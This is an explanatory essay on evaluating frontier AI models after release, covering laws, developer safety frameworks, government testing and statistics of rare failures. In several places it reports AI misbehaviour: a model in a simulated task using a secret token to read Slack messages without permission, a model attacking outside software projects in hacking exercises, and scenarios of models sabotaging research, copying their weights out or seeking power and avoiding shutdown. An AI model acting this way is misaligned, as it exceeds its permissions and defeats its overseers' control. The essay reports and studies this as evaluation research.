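# Evaluating frontier AI models after release: purpose, scope and who should do it

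## What post-release evaluation is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. One such model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for its user. Developers test these models before releasing them to the public. Post-release evaluation is the deliberate study of a model after its release, including its safeguards, how people use it or what effects it has, to judge risk.

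People disagree about what post-release evaluation should cover and who should do it. It could be limited to the few catastrophic dangers that dominate testing before release (weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control) or include more common harms as well. The work could be left to developers, government institutes and the firms they invite, or also involve reviewers from outside government and the industry.

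### The model and how it reaches people

Frontier models are usually defined by capability or by the amount of computation used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI developers, counts a system as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers have preferred computation because they can count it. California's statute, which an archive of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. New York has since adopted nearly the same wording, according to a law firm's note, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A model that falls more than a year behind the best no longer meets the capability test, but some people will still be using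 it, and a fixed computation threshold continues to cover it.

Most people use AI models through apps, such as chatbots. Developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In both cases the developer controls the model and can change or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and change the model.

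The same model is often available in several ways at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People use it on a website, through the API or inside other firms' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. A developer told only that "Claude" did something wrong can do little about it.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's properties, tests and safeguards. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at deployment, and a system card can serve as that report. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators took part. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes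 the adoption of such documents as uneven and adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Before and after

Pre-release review is for deciding whether a developer may release a model, when, and with what safeguards. After release, evaluators find out what the model is doing and what should change. They can study real users, but they have fewer options for acting. Bogen points out in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that work done before release can shape a system's design, though it may miss harms that appear only in the real world. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, corrections to a released model have to be made too quickly to allow retraining the whole model.

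Developers publish most of their evaluations of social effects, such as bias and environmental impact, when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 evaluations that developers had reported on their own models, and 1,302 (87%) were published with the model. Later evaluations tended to be more detailed, but they could come long after release. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, when many customers had already chosen it. These counts cover only published results, so they don't show how much developers test in private.

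### Monitoring, incident reports and audits

Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI* that people in the field often use "auditing", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to expose its faults), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a chatbot starts giving bolder advice about medicines after an update.

Suppose an update made a chatbot's advice about medicines more dangerous. Monitoring would pick up a signal, perhaps a drop in the share of questions that the chatbot declines. An incident report would record one event, such as a user taking a dangerous dose. In an audit, auditors would check the developer against a standard or its own promises, such as whether it reran its safety tests before the update, as its policy requires. In an evaluation, evaluators would put the same questions to the old and new versions, have pharmacists grade the answers, and conclude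 whether the advice had become more dangerous and what the developer should do.

The fullest official account of monitoring comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body within the standards agency NIST that tests frontier models. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops to sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. Vadlamani and colleagues later adopted the same six as targets for audits.

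| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | What Vadlamani and colleagues would examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Worse performance as real inputs drift away from the training data |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Data pipelines, logging, uptime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether users trust the model too much; feedback loops |
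| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Whether guardrails hold against hostile inputs |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Requirements on fairness, privacy and safety |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Discrimination and other harms across whole populations |

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement after deployment, including evaluation. A narrower sense that excludes evaluation is more useful here, because a company can collect signals continuously without anyone deciding what they mean. The list is broad, but it covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out economic trends and other society-wide indicators. Human factors received a larger share of attention in the workshops than in the papers, while security received a smaller share.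 Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. This is a modest inference from counts of remarks and excerpts, though it fits the complaint that testing has been too narrow.

Incident reporting has no row in the table because Rao and colleagues treat it as a method that serves all six categories. An incident has already happened, whereas a flaw, as Longpre and colleagues use the term, is a condition or behavior that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, and may not have hurt anyone yet. Legal definitions can be much narrower, and the overdose in the invented case would not count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Developers must report these incidents, normally within 15 days, but the term covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after a model's weights are stolen or control over it is lost, and certain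 cases of a model deceiving its developer.

Audits, unlike evaluations, need a standard fixed in advance. An Illinois law, SB 315, treats the two separately. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. A developer could pass this audit even if its model caused a kind of harm that the law does not mention.

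Without an agreed standard, an audit turns into a dispute over which standard to use. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. The same data could support two views of the tool's fairness. The news organization ProPublica found that its false alarm rates differed by race. The developer replied that it was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

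It also matters who conducts the evaluation. A first party is the developer itself, a second party is an assessor whom the developer hires or invites, and a third party is independent of the developer. An outside reviewer is a third party that is not part of government, such as a university group, a charity or a journalist. Companies use "third party" more broadly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies the term to METR and Apollo Research, although these evaluation groups were acting as second parties when they studied OpenAI's models with access to records of the models' reasoning that the company supplied. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, also uses the term "third-party assessments", which it distinguishes from wider auditing practice and from checks of regulatory compliance. A better guide than the label, from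 Bogen, is whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and what the assessor may publish.

### Release in practice

A model's release is better understood as a change in who the model can affect and who can examine it than as a single date. The two groups may grow separately and in stages.

Anthropic's 2026 releases show this. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that a preview of the company's Mythos model went to about 150 organizations in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. In June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and kept Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Notices on Anthropic's launch page record that the company suspended access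 to both models and later restored it, so a release can be reversed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions as a single underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

Anthropic has released Mythos to the approved organizations, which do real work with it, but not to anyone else. This matches SB 53, which counts giving outsiders a model to use as deployment, but not giving it to them mainly for evaluation. Mythos may well still affect people without access through its work on other people's software. An outside reviewer can test only Fable. If Fable refuses to write an attack program, that is evidence about Fable's safeguards, but it is weak evidence about what the underlying model could do.

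Sometimes a developer changes a released model without telling anyone. The model keeps its name, but earlier findings were about a different system and can't be relied on unless someone shows that they still apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit conclusions have an expiry date and be flagged for review whenever something material changes. The law is looser, because SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but lets large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide that a change is substantial. Cooley notes that enough further training could push a model over the 10²⁶ threshold even if its original training did not. A large update therefore calls for a new pre-release review of the updated version while evaluation of the old one continues.

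**Open weights that others have modified.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filters and account checks that ran on the developer's servers are not included in the download. Someone may then train the model further and share the result. It makes sense to evaluate the original and the modified version separately, since different people are responsible for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts anyone who significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities as a frontier developer too. Its definition excludes a hobbyist who adjusts the model's tone and a company that only hosts a service where customers do their own fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

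**A new product on an old model.** The product needs its own evaluation even though the model's weights have not changed, because much of what a model can do depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task in one harness and never finish it in a simpler one, as OpenAI observes. Performance also depends on how much computing the model may use. In a test of hacking ability by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the scores were still rising. Yet the product's maker may have no obligations to the state under the frontier laws. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according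 to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

**A model that only its developer uses.** This case falls outside the definition because post-release evaluation requires a release. The developer may still use the model heavily, which is a fair objection to using release as the boundary. California and New York both ask large developers for summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. In California, developers send these summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot examine such a model, but an invited outsider sometimes can. In March 2026, METR piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls the first embedded assessment of frontier AI, in which the assessor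 gets access to a developer's live internal systems.

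## What pre-release review looks for, and why its scope is narrow

Developers chose most of the dangers that testers check for before a release. They list them in frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds them. The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

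### The dangers on the list

The frameworks agree closely on weapons and hacking, and much less on anything else.

| Danger | Frameworks that name it, out of 12 | Which ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyberattack, including malware | 11 | All but Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
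| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |

These counts come from sorting the threats that METR lists for each company into common categories. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category, for instance, includes AI research, so it appears in two rows. Automated AI research is on the list because a model that does the work of expert researchers could speed up AI development. The bottom three rows come almost entirely from Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks cover the risks of particular uses as well as catastrophes.

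Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds for these dangers, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a person when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a "High" model, and also during development if the model is "Critical".

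Developers combine several kinds of test to assess a model's capabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. It also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

Such thresholds are based on what a model adds to the means people already have. In its framework, Meta explicitly considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This approach suits weapons, where the worry is that a few more people become able to build one, but it is a poor fit for common harms. For example, people got bad medical advice long before chatbots, so a chatbot that gives bad advice adds no new ability, even if it advises millions of people.

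Most frameworks provide for testing after release. Nine of the twelve specify when or how often the developer must evaluate a model, usually during training, before deployment and after it. All twelve also have a procedure for revising the framework. But repeating a biology test every few months will only reveal changes in the model's biology capabilities. To discover a danger missing from its list, a developer has to look for it, for example in complaints or records of use, and a schedule for repeating the listed tests does not require this.

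### What the government tests

American government testing has a similar focus. CAISI, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

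The agreements also allow CAISI to assess models after deployment, so its testing is limited more by subject than by timing. The announcement is about national security and the state of international competition in AI. The range of subjects may have narrowed further. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The letter is better evidence that CAISI is becoming more secretive than that it is testing for less, since the center may still run those tests without publishing the results.

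President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added another layer of review. It gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring only the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order does not mention biology, loss of control or harm to ordinary users as subjects for testing. It also rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license.

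The departments finished the detailed framework on 1 August, and the White House has kept it private. Most public knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the White House's 4 August meetings with invited companies. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

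Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only participating companies would receive the details, and that outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. More than 25 organizations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that they complained that secrecy favors the largest developers, since the White House had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview.

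The nonprofit Protect Democracy also sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

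### The case for a short list

Five arguments support limiting pre-release review to a few severe dangers. Release can be irreversible, delay has serious drawbacks, testers have little time, some tests need secrecy, and anyone with the power to block a release needs a definite standard. Each argument has some merit, but not all of them support the current list of dangers.

Release is most clearly irreversible for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did for a time in June 2026, but some harm may still be permanent. For example, cutting off access does little for the victims of a biological attack that someone has already used the model to prepare. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to check every frontier model for mass-casualty dangers before release, and to check open models hardest.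 The White House framework leaves open models out, and Axios reports that it includes an explicit statement that nothing should be read as restricting them once released. A voluntary American scheme could hardly bind foreign developers, but it could have invited American developers of open models to take part.

Catastrophic harms differ from ordinary ones in that the damage could be enormous before anyone has time to react. Irreversibility is a weaker distinction, since a death after bad medical advice is irreversible too. When harm builds up case by case, evaluators have a chance to notice it and the developer has a chance to fix it. That is a fair reason to deal with such harms after release, provided that someone is actually looking for them then.

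Delaying a release loses the developer sales and may leave other people less protected. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These defenders go without a new model while it is under review. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, so someone in the administration evidently thought that was too long.

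It is less clear how much testing for more dangers would add to the delay. Different teams can test for different dangers at the same time, and a test adds no delay if the developer doesn't have to wait for its result before release. The preference for near-final models probably matters more. Testers learn most from the version the public will get, but by the time it exists, the developer is ready to sell it and each further day is expensive. Testing earlier versions would relieve this pressure, but the results may not hold for the finished model.

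The order gives officials at most 30 days, which is tight even for the dangers on the short list. Scores in UK AISI's hacking test were still rising at the largest computing budget, so a hurried test can easily underestimate a model's ability. Spreading the same testers over twenty subjects instead of four would make that worse. But the period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before general release. Anthropic's Mythos preview, for example, went to selected organizations about two months before the public got a model of that class. When a developer releases in stages, reviewers could use the extra weeks to test subjects that the first 30 days left out.

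The time limit also depends on how long governments and developers choose to wait before release. The limit is a reason to review the most dangerous subjects first, but it is little evidence of how important the others are.

Secrecy is best justified for the tests themselves. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may also serve as instructions for making one, and a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to do well on them. Classified testing also lets government experts use what they know about real attacks. These reasons don't require keeping secret who must take the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the attack benchmarks classified while publishing a regularly updated screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers know whether the review covers them. The order already permits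 officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Secrecy has spread beyond the tests. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, one of the letter's two recipients, among the officials who gave the instruction. The need to protect a hacking benchmark cannot fully explain the instruction, because testers can report a conclusion without publishing the questions. Tests on most subjects outside the short list do not need protection at all, since reading a test of whether a chatbot discriminates between job applicants, for example, does not make anyone more dangerous.

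A definite standard matters most where somebody can stop a release. A company that may lose months of sales should know the rule in advance and be able to show that it has complied. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, takes this approach by requiring developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Such tiers are easier to write for hacking than for something like emotional dependence on a chatbot, where specialists would first have to agree on what counts as harm and how much is too much.

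The existing short list doesn't meet this standard very well, though. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, and two competent biologists could disagree about whether a given model does. The White House framework reportedly leaves its main terms undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision.

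A longer list of dangers could make it easier for officials to block releases arbitrarily, because they would have more grounds to use against a company they dislike. Protect Democracy accuses the Trump administration of having retaliated against AI companies before, and anyone who shares that concern has good reason to keep the grounds for blocking a release few and precise. But this applies only to blocking. A tester can also measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice and publish the figure without delaying the release. Together, the five claims make a decent case for a short list of dangers that can stop a release, but they don't show that reviewers should avoid studying anything else, especially after release, when the time pressure is gone.

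### Whether there should be a gate

People who accept a short list still disagree about whether passing the tests should be a condition of release. The think tank Third Way favors mandatory vetting. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer with the most to hide can decline to take part. But mandatory vetting would need a firmer legal basis than an executive order. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so without either. Going through Congress would take longer, but the rules would at least be public.

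The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, prefers a short voluntary test. Its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order instead created a licensing system that is involuntary in practice. It gives two examples from June: the government's part in ending public access to Anthropic's Fable, and what appeared to be a government request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. The second is better evidence about pre-release review, because Fable was already on sale when the public lost access to it.

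This worry crosses party lines. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a think tank on the left, calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes a de facto licensing system. If they are right, the United States has such a system without the published standard that would justify it. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request, whatever the order says about licenses. Two episodes in one month are limited evidence, but the framework's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to collect more.

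Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who write on AI policy, doubt that restricting release should be the main defense. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. The order also does a good deal to build resilience. It sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it tells agencies to strengthen their own systems. Giving trusted partners early access to a model helps too, because defenders can use it before most attackers can.

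Resilience looks most promising against hacking, where the same model that finds a flaw can help repair it, though someone still has to install the patch. It looks weaker against biological weapons, because nobody can send out a vaccine for an unknown pathogen the way they can a software update. This difference supports a strict gate more for biology than for cybersecurity, but testing under the order covers only cyber capabilities. Resilience also creates more work after release, because defenders need to know how people are using a model and which protections are failing before they can decide what to strengthen.

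### Whether release is the right boundary

All of these positions share the assumption that danger begins at release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that this assumption relies too heavily on a comparison with ordinary products. A car or a toy mainly endangers its users, so testing it before sale makes sense, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

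METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone may steal the weights and use the model without safeguards. Employees may misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons, while nobody outside the company knows it exists. Or the model itself may pursue goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. It could do so during training, before any pre-release test. A test run after months of internal use cannot prevent harm that has already occurred.

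The essay also applies the argument from irreversibility to training, which it considers the hardest decision to reverse apart from publishing the weights. A developer can take a model off a public API and stop its own staff from using it, but once it has trained the model, somebody may steal the weights even if the company does nothing further with them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights, and disclose how they make these decisions.

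This is a strong objection to treating pre-release review as sufficient, and METR claims no more than that. In footnotes, METR accepts that testing before deployment can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime, and that responsible developers probably need it. Release also matters a great deal for other harms, because the users change from a few thousand employees who know the system well to millions of strangers, including children, people in a mental health crisis and people who simply believe what the model tells them. The dangerous period for harms from mass use starts at release, while for theft or sabotage it starts with training.

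Governments and companies have begun to deal with the earlier period. Examples include the state laws on summaries of internal risk and the secure storage and access logs in the White House framework, although the storage and logs reportedly apply only during the 30-day review. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Because the accord is voluntary, its value will depend on whether outsiders can learn what the audits find.

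METR also criticized pre-release testing as closed-door work by a few select organizations. It wanted independent experts to scrutinize the measures developers take, and the public to know about them. Since then, the American government has tested more models and, if reports about CAISI are correct, published less about them.

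## What testing before release cannot measure

More time, more testers and less secrecy would improve pre-release review, but it would still miss some of a model's risks. Some failures are so rare that they may not appear until millions of people use the model. Evaluators can detect small increases in common harms only by comparing very large groups. People also use a released model in ways that testers did not try, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

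### Rare failures

A chatbot that answers 10,000 test questions safely may still fail sometimes. One that gives an unsafe answer once in every 20,000, on average, would pass this test about 60% of the time.

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually discard values of p that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so the bound lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

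For 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, that rate means 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million clean trials, as many as three days of real use. The daily volume in this example is hypothetical but plausible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

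The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question reveal little about other questions. If the tests are harder than ordinary use, the real failure rate may be well under the bound. If they leave out a group of users who encounter failures more often, the real rate may be above it. The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

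Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. Models' answers vary randomly, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's "elicitation probability". Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and they found that these highest values rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts increases.

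Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores, such as one that only 1 in 100,000 prompts would exceed.

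On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability. Suppose p is 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases would each cut it by another third, to about 2.0, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should get a harmful answer roughly 13% of the time.

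Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with tens or hundreds of thousands, and compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

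| What they forecast | Error of their method | Error of the simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | about 50 | about 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | about 20 | about 300 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but much of it comes from a minority of very inaccurate forecasts, since 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller trial that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than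 half the time.

Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. The method alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

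Their results also illustrate that one answer is weak evidence of how a model will respond to the same request again. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

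Other researchers have extended this work. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasts to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and trains them so that a small sample predicts their worst cases better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and proposes a scoring method that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

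These methods let testers predict the results of many more trials of a similar kind. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and they assumed that the mix of prompts stayed the same. They also suggest running the forecasts on live traffic after release, when evaluators can correct them as new evidence arrives and changes in use reduce their accuracy less.

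### Small rises in common harms

Some harms occur in any large group of people, with or without AI. Suppose 1.0 in every 1,000 users has a mental health crisis in a given period, and a new model raises this to 1.1. With 100 million users, that is 10,000 more people in crisis.

To detect it, an evaluator could compare a group that uses the new model with a similar group that does not. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (5% significance) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of people needed in each group is then

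n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. Putting in p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0011 gives about 1.6 million users per group. A trial with 10,000 in each would expect 10 cases in one group and 11 in the other, while chance alone commonly moves such counts by three or more. No developer has 3.2 million testers before a release.

Single cases cannot settle the question either. If the model causes one case in eleven, the other ten would have happened anyway, and usually nothing in a particular case reveals whether the model caused it. A transcript may show that the chatbot gave terrible advice, which is a good reason to fix it, but the transcript rarely shows what the person would have done without that advice.

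Even with many users, a comparison can be unfair because people who choose a new model may differ from those who don't. For example, people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. A developer can avoid this problem by giving an update to a random half of its users first. It would still need to find out what happened to those users, and chat records often end before the outcome occurs.

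A smaller study can detect the harm if it is concentrated among certain users. A rise from 1.0 to 1.1 overall could mean that the rate doubled for a tenth of users and stayed the same for everyone else. An evaluator who knew which tenth to study would need only about 23,500 people per group.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe a real case of a concentrated harm from medicine. Reports to VAERS, a US database of adverse events after vaccination, helped reveal heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccines. The finding led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. In their view, side effects in groups that trials have under-tested are nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug is in use.

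### Changed conditions of use

Customers keep connecting models to new tools, some of which did not exist when the developer ran its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nobody had explicitly allowed it to take the token. Without access to the service, Astra could only have given advice.

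Customers may also fine-tune a model, which changes the weights that the developer tested. More often they write their own system instructions, which the model receives before a user's first message. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of these, for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine, and studied how they affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

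A few words in the instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. A customer who leaves out such an instruction could get very different behavior from the same model.

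Vadlamani and colleagues note that users also adjust their behavior in response to a system's output, and that the resulting feedback can amplify the system's biases. Attackers learn which requests succeed, but the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt.

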